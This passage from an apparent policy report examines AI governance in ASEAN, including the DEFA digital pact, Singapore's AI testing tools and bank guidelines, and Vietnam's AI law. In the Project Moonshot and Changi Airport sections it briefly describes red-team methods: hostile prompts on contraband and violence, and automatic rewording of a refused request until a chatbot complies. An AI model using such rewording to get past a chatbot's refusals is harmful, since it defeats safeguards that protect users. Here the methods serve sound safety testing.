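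#### Source code and room to regulate

DEFA may affect AI safety through provisions that are not about AI. JETRO expected the agreement to protect companies from being forced to disclose their source code, with exceptions for national security. Software exporters want this protection because a government that demands code can pass it to a local competitor. But a regulator investigating an unfair credit-scoring system may have a good reason to examine the code.

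If DEFA's only exception were for national security, a Singaporean firm could argue that a Philippine supervisor's demand to inspect its scoring software broke the treaty. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada avoids this problem by letting regulators require source code for a specific investigation. DEFA may contain a similar exception, since PostToday's *ศุภจีชูบทบาทไทยดันอาเซียนลงนาม DEFA จ่อมีผลกลางปี 2570* (2026) describes a balance between innovation and governments' freedom to regulate in the public interest. But if the exception is badly drafted, DEFA could still restrict AI regulators more firmly than it does AI companies.

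PostToday also mentions regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. These could help a regulator learn how an AI system behaves before millions of people use it, but they depend on the regulator having staff who can tell a good trial from a bad one.

### When DEFA takes effect

Reports differ on when the agreement will enter into force. According to Cepeda, Singapore's trade ministry expects it to do so 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. Thailand's commerce minister gave the same month in bangkokbiznews' *'ศุภจี' ปิดดีล DEFA* (2026), but said that each country first had to complete its domestic procedures. EconoTimes' *ASEAN Signs Digital Pact as Wong Urges Payment and Energy Links* (2026) attributes an earlier date, "early 2027", to ASEAN. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, also said "early 2027", but about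 the first projects under the pact, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

May 2027 is the best supported start date for ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), though it looks more like a target than a certainty. Thailand still has to ratify the agreement, and a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to as well. ASEAN has missed such targets before. Its 2009 agreement on trade in goods gave members 180 days to finish their procedures, but they took nearly fifteen months. The 2019 agreement on electronic commerce, which DEFA will replace, took almost three years. The Philippines signed RCEP in November 2020, but its Senate approved it only in February 2023. JETRO had forecast that DEFA would start in late 2027 or 2028, which could still happen if every member must ratify and one parliament is slow.

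Members will not all move at the same speed after that either. Cepeda reports that DEFA lets those that are ready begin a project and others join later. Singapore and Malaysia could, for instance, agree to recognise each other's AI tests without waiting for Laos. Gan's examples of priority projects were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, and did not include AI safety.

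### Data protection: a soft framework and many laws

Members' record on data protection suggests that the legal form of an ASEAN text does not decide whether they follow it. In November 2016 ASEAN's telecommunications and IT ministers adopted a Framework on Personal Data Protection, which set out principles such as consent, accuracy and security. It recorded the participants' intentions and expressly created no legal obligations. Over the next nine years, five members passed general data protection laws: Laos in 2017, Thailand in 2019, Indonesia in 2022, and Brunei and Vietnam in 2025.

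The framework was probably less successful than the order of events makes it look. Malaysia had passed its law in 2010, and Singapore and the Philippines in 2012, so the framework partly summarised what some members were already doing. The later laws also contain provisions that could not have come from its short list of principles. Thailand's act applies to some companies abroad and follows the structure of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Indonesia's law allows fines of up to 2% of annual revenue.

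The timing suggests other causes as well. European rules gave Asian exporters a commercial reason to want recognisable data protection at home. Indonesia's parliament had been considering a data protection bill since 2020 and passed it in September 2022, weeks after a hacker known as Bjorka began publishing leaked Indonesian data. Pressure from foreign customers and angry citizens gives a government stronger reasons to legislate than a regional framework can.

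The framework may still have helped a little by giving officials a shared vocabulary. Its one practical successor came in 2021, when ASEAN published model contract clauses, based on the framework's principles, for companies that send personal data across borders. Companies don't have to use the clauses, but those that put them in a contract can enforce them in court. The same method would suit AI. A hospital and its software supplier could adopt standard clauses on testing, incident reports and access to records, which would give the hospital a legal claim that neither ASEAN guide provides.

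### Haze: a binding treaty and more smoke

Fires on Indonesian plantations and peatland regularly send smoke over Singapore and Malaysia. After a disastrous fire season in 1997–98, ASEAN's members negotiated the Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution and signed it in June 2002. It came into force in November 2003 for the states that had ratified it. Indonesia, where most of the fires burned, did not ratify it until 2014.

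The fires of 2015 were among the worst on record, and Indonesia was a full party to the treaty by then. Researchers at Harvard and Columbia estimated that the smoke caused about 100,000 early deaths in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, though the governments disputed the figure. Severe haze returned in 2019.

ASEAN's haze treaty was binding, but it was weak in almost every other respect. Parties had to prevent and monitor fires and cooperate with their neighbours, but the treaty didn't limit how much smoke could cross their borders. A state could send firefighters only with the consent of the country where the fires were burning. The parties were to settle disputes through consultation or negotiation, and no court or panel could order a government to act. Singapore eventually passed its own law in 2014, which made companies liable for causing haze in Singapore even if they had lit the fires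 in another country.

The haze agreement was binding, but its terms were imprecise and it delegated little authority, so it is evidence only about treaties of that kind, not about binding rules in general. DEFA's AI provisions are probably of that kind too. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and these two also differ in who stood to gain. Many exporters wanted data laws, while plantation companies profited from cheap land clearing.

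Both situations occur in AI. A Vietnamese software firm with European customers has a reason to want credible safety rules at home. A lender whose scoring system wrongly refuses loans to market traders may lose very little, because the traders bear most of the harm. People most need protection in the lender's case, but a regional text is more likely to be followed by national action in the software firm's.

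### Did the guides shape national AI law?

Han-Wei Liu of Singapore Management University provides the fullest legal comparison, covering Vietnam's statute, Thailand's draft bill, Malaysia's proposed framework and Singapore's mix of guidance and existing law. He finds that ASEAN's guides establish a voluntary "normative floor", a set of shared principles on which each member can build as it chooses (*Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

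Liu tests this against the idea of a Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In the strong legal form of this effect, governments copy those rules into their own statutes. None of the four countries has done so with the EU's AI Act. They share many of its concepts but differ sharply over which systems the law covers, how it ranks risks, who supervises, who pays for harm, and how sandboxes work. Liu calls this selective adaptation and traces the differences to domestic legal traditions, institutions and development goals. Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia also use their AI legislation to build up a domestic industry, whereas Singapore pursues that aim through investment and national strategies rather than an AI statute.

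This is good evidence against copying from Europe, but much weaker evidence that the guides had any effect. By Liu's own account, the guides' principles largely match those of the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. If a Thai bill requires transparency, its drafters could have taken the principle from any of these bodies. To show the guides' influence, one would need to find a later national text that contains something distinctive to them, such as the chart of severity and probability.

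The ASEAN Guide may not have shaped Malaysia's national guidelines, which followed seven months later, in September 2024. Both documents have seven principles, but Malaysia's are different and had already appeared in its AI roadmap for 2021–2025. The Guide more plausibly influenced Brunei, which had no earlier policy to build on. In mid-2024 Brunei's technology regulator began consulting on a national guide to AI governance and ethics with almost the same title as the ASEAN Guide. The ASEAN Guide thus seems to have prompted further guidance, mainly where a small administration needed a text to start from.

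Liu judges that the "ASEAN Way" of shared principles and national choice is functioning "largely as designed". That judgement is about legal architecture and concerns the first of the four steps from rule to safety. His comparison does not measure whether banks in the four countries test their software.

He expects the next difficulty to be interoperability, meaning whether a company that satisfies one country's rules can use the same evidence in another. Members also align with different foreign partners on technology and supply chains, so they could come to define "trustworthy AI" differently. One government may trust a model because it has passed tests and has human oversight, while another may reject it because of the country it comes from, whatever the tests show.

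### Existing law and the eleven members

Liu calls Singapore's approach the "adjacent-law model", which combines voluntary AI frameworks that the government revises often with general and industry-specific laws that already bind companies. He argues that a country can credibly govern AI risks this way, and that having an AI act is not a reliable sign that a country can govern those risks. The argument depends on the country having a dense body of existing law and regulators who understand the technology.

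The table lists each member's AI rules and the year it first passed a general data protection statute. These statutes are among the most important related laws because so many AI systems process personal data.

| Member | Rules written for AI, late 2026 | Data protection statute, as of the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Voluntary guide | 2025 |
| Cambodia | No statute | None |
| Indonesia | Ethics circular; binding rules in draft | 2022 |
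| Laos | No statute | 2017, electronic data only |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines; bill due in parliament in early 2027 | 2010 |
| Myanmar | No statute | None |
| Philippines | Several bills, none enacted | 2012 |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks | 2012 |
| Thailand | Voluntary guidance; bill in draft | 2019 |
| Timor-Leste | No statute | None |
| Vietnam | Statute in force since March 2026 | 2025, after a 2023 decree |

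Neither Singapore nor Cambodia has an AI statute, but a Singaporean whose bank's chatbot leaks personal details can complain to a data protection regulator that can fine the bank. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had little related law to support a voluntary AI guide. Preparation for AI is uneven in other ways too. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, from the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), counted only six members with explicit AI strategies before the recent round of legislation. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* credits members with significant progress through newer frameworks but still finds large disparities.

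**Malaysia** has an adjacent law with a large gap. Its Personal Data Protection Act covers commercial transactions but exempts the federal and state governments. A private insurer that misuses customers' data in an AI system can be penalised under the act, but a ministry that misuses welfare applicants' data in the same way cannot. The planned AI bill could close this gap, but only if it applies to public bodies. Liu describes the Malaysian proposal as combining risk control with state support for AI capability, so the government would use the same law to restrain and promote the industry.

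The Philippines has gone further in applying existing law. In December 2024 its National Privacy Commission issued an advisory on how the Data Privacy Act of 2012 applies to AI systems that process personal data. The advisory created no new AI statute, but it carries more weight than ethical principles because the duties it explains were already binding. It does not cover every danger, since a chatbot may give a user harmful medical advice without misusing personal data.

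Philippine legislators have introduced several broader AI bills, including a Senate proposal for an AI regulation act. Bills that do not pass lapse at the end of each three-year Congress, so those that failed before mid-2025 had to start again. In January 2024 the speaker of the House, Martin Romualdez, announced that the Philippines would propose an ASEAN-wide legal framework for AI, based on its own draft legislation, when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. Congress had not passed that legislation when the chairmanship began. At the Manila summit in November, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that the Philippines would complete all 19 of its priority economic projects by the end of the year, as Nuval reports, and he singled out DEFA.

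## Singapore: voluntary testing backed by existing law

Singapore is the ASEAN country where voluntary guidance is most likely to make deployed models safer. It has no general AI statute, but its agencies write detailed guidance, give away software for testing AI systems, and supervise banks and other companies under older laws that carry penalties.

### The model frameworks

Singapore's data protection regulator wrote the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecommunications and promotes the digital industry. Its two principles are that AI-assisted decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should put people first. The framework turns these principles into advice under the four headings that the ASEAN Guide later adopted. The second edition, in January 2020, added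 company examples and more on robustness.

Both editions were mainly for deployers of predictive software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) addresses the whole supply chain, because a bank that rents a large language model cannot inspect the data it was trained on. It covers the same nine areas as ASEAN's Expanded Guide. The framework developed from a discussion paper that IMDA wrote with the AI company Aicadium and the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary for AI testing.

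The January 2026 framework covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight or making a payment. An agent's mistake may be harder to catch in time than a chatbot's wrong answer, because the agent may already have completed a transfer. IMDA therefore advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before launch, have a named person approve important actions, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has warned that agents can malfunction and weaken human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI*, and the government is testing some agents with Google.

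None of these frameworks carries a penalty. Singapore differs from its neighbours in what it has built around them.

### AI Verify: a self-test for predictive models

IMDA launched AI Verify in May 2022 for traditional AI, such as credit scoring. A company uses it as follows:

1. It installs the free software on its own computers and loads its model and a set of test data.
2. The software runs technical tests. For fairness, it compares results between groups that the company specifies, such as men and women. For explainability, it estimates which inputs influence the result most. For robustness, it alters the inputs slightly and measures how much the model's performance drops.
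3. Employees answer a list of process checks, for example on who is responsible for the system and where its data came from, and note their evidence.
4. The software combines the test results and the answers in a report.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is 71 pages long and covers a mock credit-risk model. It has 85 process checks, with the answers spread fairly evenly among "yes", "no" and "not applicable". A model does not fail for a "no" answer, but the company gives its reason for leaving out the check and should review from time to time whether it still holds.

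AI Verify goes further than the 39-question form in the ASEAN Guide because it measures the model itself. Its report would show a lender a gap in approval rates between men and women. But the lender would still choose the test data and the groups to compare, and decide whether the gap was acceptable and whether anyone outside the company saw the result.

### Project Moonshot: testing chatbots and other applications

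AI Verify's statistical tests do not suit chatbots, which can phrase the same answer in many different ways. In 2024, the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, open-source software that tests chatbots by combining benchmarks with red teaming.

The tester connects Moonshot to a model or a finished application. For a benchmark, the tester picks a ready-made set of prompts or uploads one. Moonshot sends the prompts, collects the answers and scores them by a chosen measure, such as the share of harmful requests the chatbot refused. It then reports a score and a grade for each test. In red teaming, a person writes hostile prompts and compares the replies of several systems. Moonshot can also generate variations of these prompts automatically, for instance by rewording a refused request until the chatbot complies.

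Testing the finished application can reveal faults that a test of the underlying model would miss. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) developed a method for such tests on applications in use at their own organisation. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) warns in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* that even a model with excellent scores in public rankings may fail once deployers connect it to their own data and workflows.

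IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* gives companies a procedure for testing an application before launch. The consultation version covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The later version covers five risks and discusses how to decide what scores are good enough and how much testing an application needs. The kit is voluntary, so a company may skip the tests or launch an application that does badly on them.

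### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a trial of outside testing. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of the 33 organisations were in Singapore, and the rest were from Europe, North America, Hong Kong and Taiwan. None came from another ASEAN member, although one chatbot in the trial serves public bodies and utilities in Malaysia.

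The foundation counts 16 of the 17 applications as live, but seven of these were trial versions or open only to selected users. Of all 17, twelve were for staff and five for customers or the public. In twelve cases, a person checked the output as part of the normal workflow. The pilot therefore mostly covered systems whose mistakes an employee had a chance to catch.

| Deployer | Application | Example of a risk it wanted to test |
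|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or follow-up advice for a patient |
| Synapxe | Public health chatbot | Answers that endanger a user's wellbeing |
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Bias by sex and race |
| Standard Chartered | Draft emails to wealthy clients | Breaches of rules on investment advice |
| Checkmate | Scam and fact checker | Attackers getting it to label a scam as genuine |
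| Fourtitude | Customer-service chatbot | Content offensive to religious or ethnic groups in Malaysia |

Inaccuracy was the most common concern, in 15 of the 17 cases, while only five deployers prioritized unfair bias. Testers rarely found ready-made benchmarks useful, except for general problems such as toxic language, because public tests do not cover material specific to one deployer, such as a hospital's files. Thirteen participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Fourteen testers used a second language model to grade the answers, and people usually checked a sample of the grades.

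The hospital's tester, Softserve, first compared the application's final recommendation with a medical expert's. It then checked whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, such as the number of polyps found in a colonoscopy. Finally, it put the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see which recommendation resulted. The hospital would then know whether a wrong recommendation came from misreading the report or from misapplying the guidelines.

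#### Testing Changi Airport's chatbot

The most detailed published case is that of AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions on Changi Airport's website and app. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two foreign companies tested it. The Paris firm PRISM Eval sent a copy of the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts on subjects such as hate, contraband and violence. A language model scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

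Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, instead simulated about 100 conversations with ordinary customers on each topic. Its software split every answer into claims and checked each one against the airport's information. It also looked for needless refusals, since a chatbot that refuses every question avoids harm but doesn't help passengers.

PRISM Eval planned a first test, improvements to the chatbot, and a second test. Comparing the scores would show whether the chatbot's behavior had changed, which is the third of the four steps from rule to safety, but the case study contains no scores from either test. PRISM Eval also found no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be, so the airport judged the results against its own expectations.

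#### Results and test sizes

The pilot's organisers "sought no access" to test results and studied how companies chose and ran their tests. The main report therefore contains no failure rates and does not name any release that a deployer delayed, changed or withdrew because of the pilot. Confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the tested applications became safer.

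The tests were also small. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total. A chatbot that passes 300 randomly chosen tests without an error could still have a true error rate as high as 1% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, a service that handles 5,000 questions a day would give about 50 wrong answers.

Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 random prompts. A guest article in the main report, by a co-founder of Guardrails AI, puts the number at approximately 10,000, but that many would have only a 63% chance of hitting such a failure even once. Testers can find failures with fewer prompts by targeting likely weak points, as PRISM Eval did, but then the airport cannot use the failure rate they find to estimate how often ordinary travellers will get a bad answer.

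#### The successor sandbox

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025, and extended it to AI agents. The first members of the new cohort had already joined when the foundation outlined its post-pilot plans in *What's next?*, and the foundation has since published case studies from the sandbox. Pilot participants had asked for industry standards and a scheme to accredit testers. These would make the results more useful to outsiders. A hospital, for example, could require a recognised test in its contract with a software supplier. Under the current sandbox, the deployer decides whether to take part and whether to launch.

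### How guidance gains force in banking

Banks can ignore IMDA's advice more easily than a letter from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, which licenses and inspects them.

MAS also began with principles, working with the industry in 2018 on a set covering fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The following year it began developing methods for applying them. In mid-2024 it reviewed how selected banks controlled their AI models and published its observations in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024).

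Most banks kept an inventory of where they used AI, so that a model approved for one purpose or country would not be used in another unnoticed. Several had set up committees of technology, legal, audit and risk staff. Most had adopted principles for responsible AI, but MAS described only "some" as linking those principles to specific controls and to the departments in charge of them. The second step from rule to safety often fails in this way, when an organisation writes a principle but does not assign the work.

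The review is better evidence than a survey in which companies describe themselves, because a bank has good reason not to mislead its supervisor. But MAS chose the banks, looked for good practices rather than faults, and gave no figures. It also found that banks were not yet using generative AI to deal directly with customers. Supervision may partly explain their caution, though the technology's unreliability in 2024 was enough to justify it.

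#### The AI risk guidelines are now final

MAS published draft guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations: clear responsibility for overseeing AI risks, control of those risks throughout a system's development and use, management of AI from outside suppliers, and effort in proportion to the risk.

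The expectation about suppliers addresses a weakness in both ASEAN guides. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), an institution is accountable under the final guidelines for the AI in the services it delivers, even if another company developed or runs it. If a chatbot that a bank rents from a foreign developer misleads a customer, the bank cannot simply refer MAS to the developer. The bank therefore has a reason to demand better information from the developer or choose another supplier.

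The guidelines take effect in two stages, as Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports:

- **From 7 October 2027**, institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and on systems for managing risk. In the draft, these included finding every use of AI in the firm, keeping an accurate inventory and rating how much risk each use poses, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025).
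- **By 7 October 2028**, they should also meet the expectations on staff skills and on controls over a system's whole life. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the draft, mentions representative data, explanations suited to the effect on customers, a definition of fair outcomes, and contingency plans for high-risk uses.

A lender should therefore have rated the risk of its credit-scoring software by late 2027, but it has another year to meet the detailed expectations on fairness. By then, about ten years will have passed since the 2018 principles. Singapore issued its frameworks with the speed that supporters of soft law often praise, but turning them into something a supervisor examines in every bank has been slow.

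To make the expectations workable, MAS published a handbook on managing AI risk in March 2026, written with help from a consortium of 24 financial firms and other partners, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. It is also developing safeguards for AI agents with the industry, as Lim (2026) reports in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, and plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on agents. The law publisher Conventus Law considered the draft guidelines less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected them to require major compliance work.

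#### What happens to a bank that ignores them

Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence and carries no fine, so the guidelines are soft law by the definitions used here. But MAS considers how well a firm observes them when it assesses the firm's risk, and it has binding powers to act on that assessment. It can restrict a bank's business or make it hold more capital, which costs money.

MAS has used these powers in response to technology problems, though not specifically over AI. After repeated failures of digital services at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS raised the bank's capital requirement and in November 2023 barred it from new business ventures and non-essential IT changes for six months. Bank boards that remember this will probably take the AI guidelines seriously before MAS has to penalise anyone.

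This form of enforcement is hard to observe from outside. MAS usually deals with a bank in private, partly because publicity could alarm depositors. If an inspector persuaded a bank to withdraw an unfair scoring model, the applicants it had refused might never hear of it. Researchers could not count the unfair models that inspectors caught or the ones they missed.

### Existing laws with penalties

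Outside finance, the force behind Singapore's guidance comes from several laws that address particular harms.

| Law | Relevance to AI | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | Companies must have a lawful basis for using personal data in AI and must protect the data | Up to S$1 million, or 10% of turnover in Singapore for larger firms |
| Online safety provisions of the Broadcasting Act, in force since 2023 | Large social media services must limit harmful content, including AI-generated content, and obey blocking orders | Up to S$1 million |
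| Election advertising amendments of 2024 | Nobody may publish realistic fake footage of a candidate during an election | Up to S$1 million for a social media company; a fine or jail for individuals |
| Health Products Act 2007 | Suppliers must register medical devices, including diagnostic software, before selling them | Fines or jail |

The last of these requires a check before launch, which neither ASEAN guide attempts. A supplier of software that diagnoses eye disease needs the regulator's approval whether or not it adopts a voluntary framework. The data protection law is enforced mostly after a violation. Its regulator has published advisory guidelines on using personal data in AI that explain companies' existing duties, much as the Philippine privacy commission did.

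In 2025 Parliament passed two more laws that cover more of AI's effects on individuals. One sets up an online safety commission that victims of online abuse, including sexual deepfakes, can ask to order the material's removal. The other, the Workplace Fairness Act, bans several kinds of discrimination in employment. The government plans to bring it into force by the end of 2027, and it could then apply to an employer whose software rejects applicants because of their sex or race.

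#### Few cases about AI itself

The best-known Singaporean cases concern people who used software, and the courts have not had to decide whether an AI product was safe. In 2025 the High Court ordered a lawyer to pay S$800 personally after he cited a fictitious precedent generated by an AI tool. The same reasoning applies to other professionals, who have the same duties when they use AI as in any other work.

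Existing law may be hard to apply to language models. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and one side wanted the trades undone because of the mistake. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, which it could do because the program followed fixed rules he had written. A language model's developer cannot foresee its answers this way, so a court would need a different method for deciding who knew what.

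The ban on election deepfakes covered the general election of May 2025. In their most prominent order to a platform during that campaign, the authorities used a different provision to tell Meta to block Facebook posts by foreigners. No major deepfake case emerged, perhaps because the ban deterred people from making deepfakes, or perhaps because few would have tried anyway.

### Can capable regulators replace an AI statute?

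Liu's comparison of four ASEAN countries supports Singapore's view that a country can govern AI credibly without an AI act. Banking is the best evidence for this. The Monetary Authority of Singapore knows the industry, can see a bank's internal records and can impose meaningful penalties. A general AI act would give it little that it doesn't already have, and might add a second regulator with less experience of lending.

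Singapore can also legislate quickly when it finds a gap in its laws. The government introduced its bill on election deepfakes in September 2024, and Parliament passed it in October. A narrow law like this is easier to write than a general one because it only has to define one harm. Passing one this quickly does depend on a government with a secure majority, which the Philippine sponsors of AI bills do not have.

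But even a skilled regulator can act only within its legal authority. Suppose a Singaporean asks a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain and it tells him to wait until morning. MAS, the financial regulator, has no authority because the chatbot is not a financial service. The data protection regulator has little to examine if the company handled his data properly. The health products regulator covers software that its supplier intends for medical use, and developers of general chatbots usually disclaim that purpose. The online safety rules mainly cover content that users share with one another, so a chatbot's private answer probably falls outside them. He could sue, but he would need to prove that the company was negligent and that the chatbot's answer caused the harm.

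Companion chatbots, tutoring apps and shopping assistants raise the same difficulty, and no regulator routinely asks to see their test results either. IMDA's Starter Kit is most needed for these products, but their providers do not have to use it.

A second gap is that Singapore's data protection act, like Malaysia's, exempts public agencies, so a citizen cannot take a complaint about an agency's AI system to the data protection regulator. Agencies do follow separate government rules, which may be strict, and public bodies volunteered for the assurance pilot.

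An AI act or amendments to existing laws could close these gaps with a few general duties, such as reporting serious incidents and testing consumer chatbots before launch. Singapore's model is therefore strong evidence that not every country needs a comprehensive AI act, but much weaker evidence that voluntary testing is enough for products nobody supervises.

### What other ASEAN members could copy

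The frameworks are free to translate and Moonshot is free to download, and a large Cambodian bank could manage the 50 to 100 hours of work per application. Qualified testers and suitable test data are harder to find. Every testing firm in the pilot came from Singapore or another rich economy, and even there most participants struggled to find suitable test data. Singapore has helped by leading red teaming and multilingual tests with its neighbours, but a Khmer-language bank chatbot would still need testers who know both Khmer and Cambodian banking.

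Other countries can adopt Singapore's testing software more easily than its system of supervision. Singapore's voluntary guidance is backed by regulators that can fine companies, inspect them and refuse them licences, and by courts that companies expect to enforce the regulators' decisions. In Cambodia, Myanmar or Timor-Leste, where that backing is weak, a company would lose little by ignoring a translated version of the guidance.

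Banking is the most promising place to start, since even the poorer ASEAN members have central banks that license lenders. A central bank could ask each lender to list its AI systems, the person responsible for each, and the results of a basic test. It could then examine only the few systems that decide on loans or block payments. This would take a small team rather than a new agency, and it would help borrowers who have never used a chatbot, but it would not protect patients from unsafe medical uses of AI in either Cambodia or Singapore.

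## Vietnam: the region's first comprehensive AI statute

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (Law 134/2025/QH15) turns much of what the ASEAN Guide recommends into legal duties. When it took effect on 1 March 2026, Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). But by early December 2026, none of the systems on the government's high-risk list had reached its compliance deadline, and the government had apparently not set fines for breaking the law's main duties.

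### A law, a decree and a list

The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December 2025. Its 35 articles, translated in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), apply to companies and government agencies, and to foreign as well as Vietnamese organisations. They exempt AI used exclusively for defence, security or cryptography.

The law left most details to the government, which supplied many of them in Decree 142. The prime minister signed the decree on 30 April 2026 and it took effect the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*. Decision 33, in force since 15 August, lists 46 high-risk systems.

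The law has three risk levels:

- **High risk:** systems that could significantly damage life, health, rights, public interests or national security.
- **Medium risk:** systems that could confuse, influence or manipulate users who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content.
- **Low risk:** everything else.

The medium risk level is based on deception rather than the severity of harm, so a system that could do moderate harm without deceiving anyone counts as low-risk.

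In practice, the high-risk systems are the ones on the list. Only these carry the stricter duties, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, counts 31 systems in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in court proceedings. Software that sorts job applications is not high-risk, because employment is not among the six sectors. Both healthcare entries concern surgery, so software that only diagnoses disease is not high-risk either.

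Many entries on the list apply only when an AI system decides without meaningful human review. This fits the principle, set out by science and technology minister Nguyen Manh Hung in VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*, that AI is a support tool and humans must keep ultimate responsibility in critical matters. The condition also means a company can often take its system off the list by adding a person to the process.

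### A surgical robot, step by step

Suppose a German firm sells a surgical robot to a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, and the robot's AI adjusts the depth of a cut without asking the surgeon to confirm each change. The list covers such robots, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The law and Decree 142, which Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) summarises, would require the following:

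1. **Classification.** The firm classifies its own system and prepares a dossier on the robot's purpose, setting, affected users, main input data and risk controls. It generally does not have to disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data.
2. **Conformity assessment.** Before the hospital uses the robot, an assessor confirms that it meets the law's requirements. For each listed system, Decision 33 specifies whether an outside body must certify it or the provider may assess it itself.
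3. **Notification.** The firm enters the classification on a national AI portal, which automatically issues an identification code. This is a self-declaration, so the code does not mean that an official has examined the robot.
4. **Local presence.** Every foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If outside certification is compulsory, the firm also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.
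5. **Records and human oversight.** The firm manages risks and data quality, keeps technical documents and operating logs, and designs the robot so that people can supervise it and intervene. The hospital must use the robot for its intended purpose and make sure its staff can step in.
6. **Incident reports.** If the robot seriously injures a patient, the firm must urgently fix, suspend or recall it. The firm and the hospital must send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent, or within five working days if it is serious but not urgent. A follow-up report is due within 15 days.
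7. **Compensation.** The hospital must compensate the patient even if everyone followed the rules. The exceptions are damage caused entirely by the patient's own intentional fault and, in most cases, force majeure or an emergency. The hospital can recover the money from the firm if they have agreed on this.

The last rule may improve safety more than the paperwork does, because a hospital that has to pay for a compliant robot's mistakes has a reason to ask for test results before buying and to negotiate who bears the cost.

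### Two ways to run a loan-scoring system

The two bank employees in the earlier example disagreed on whether scoring software should decide alone on 200,000 small-loan applications a year or leave every decision to a loan officer. Vietnam's Decision 33 would treat the two arrangements differently. According to a summary by Rahmat Lim & Partners, its banking entry covers AI used for credit scoring and automated decisions on granting or paying out loans "without independent approval by credit officers".

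| Duty or right | Software decides alone | Loan officer independently decides every case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | High | Probably low |
| Dossier and notice to the ministry | Yes | No |
| Conformity assessment | Yes | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Compensation even if the bank followed the rules | Yes | No |

The second version drops straight from high risk to low because a scoring program that only bank staff see is unlikely to deceive applicants about AI. The ASEAN Guide left the two employees to decide whether software that lends on its own is high-risk. The law classifies it as high-risk, however small the loans.

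But the bank could keep the software off the list with superficial reviews. Proper reviews would take about 33,000 hours a year, while thirty-second reviews would take about 1,700, roughly one full-time job. An inspector could argue that such approvals are not "independent". However, the bank would not have to notify the ministry about a low-risk system, so the inspector might never learn of the system.

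The wording also raises a problem for refused applicants. If the software rejects weak applications automatically and loan officers approve only the rest, an officer will have approved every loan, and the bank could argue that its system is not on the list. But no person would have reviewed the applications of the 6,000 traders whom the software wrongly refuses each year.

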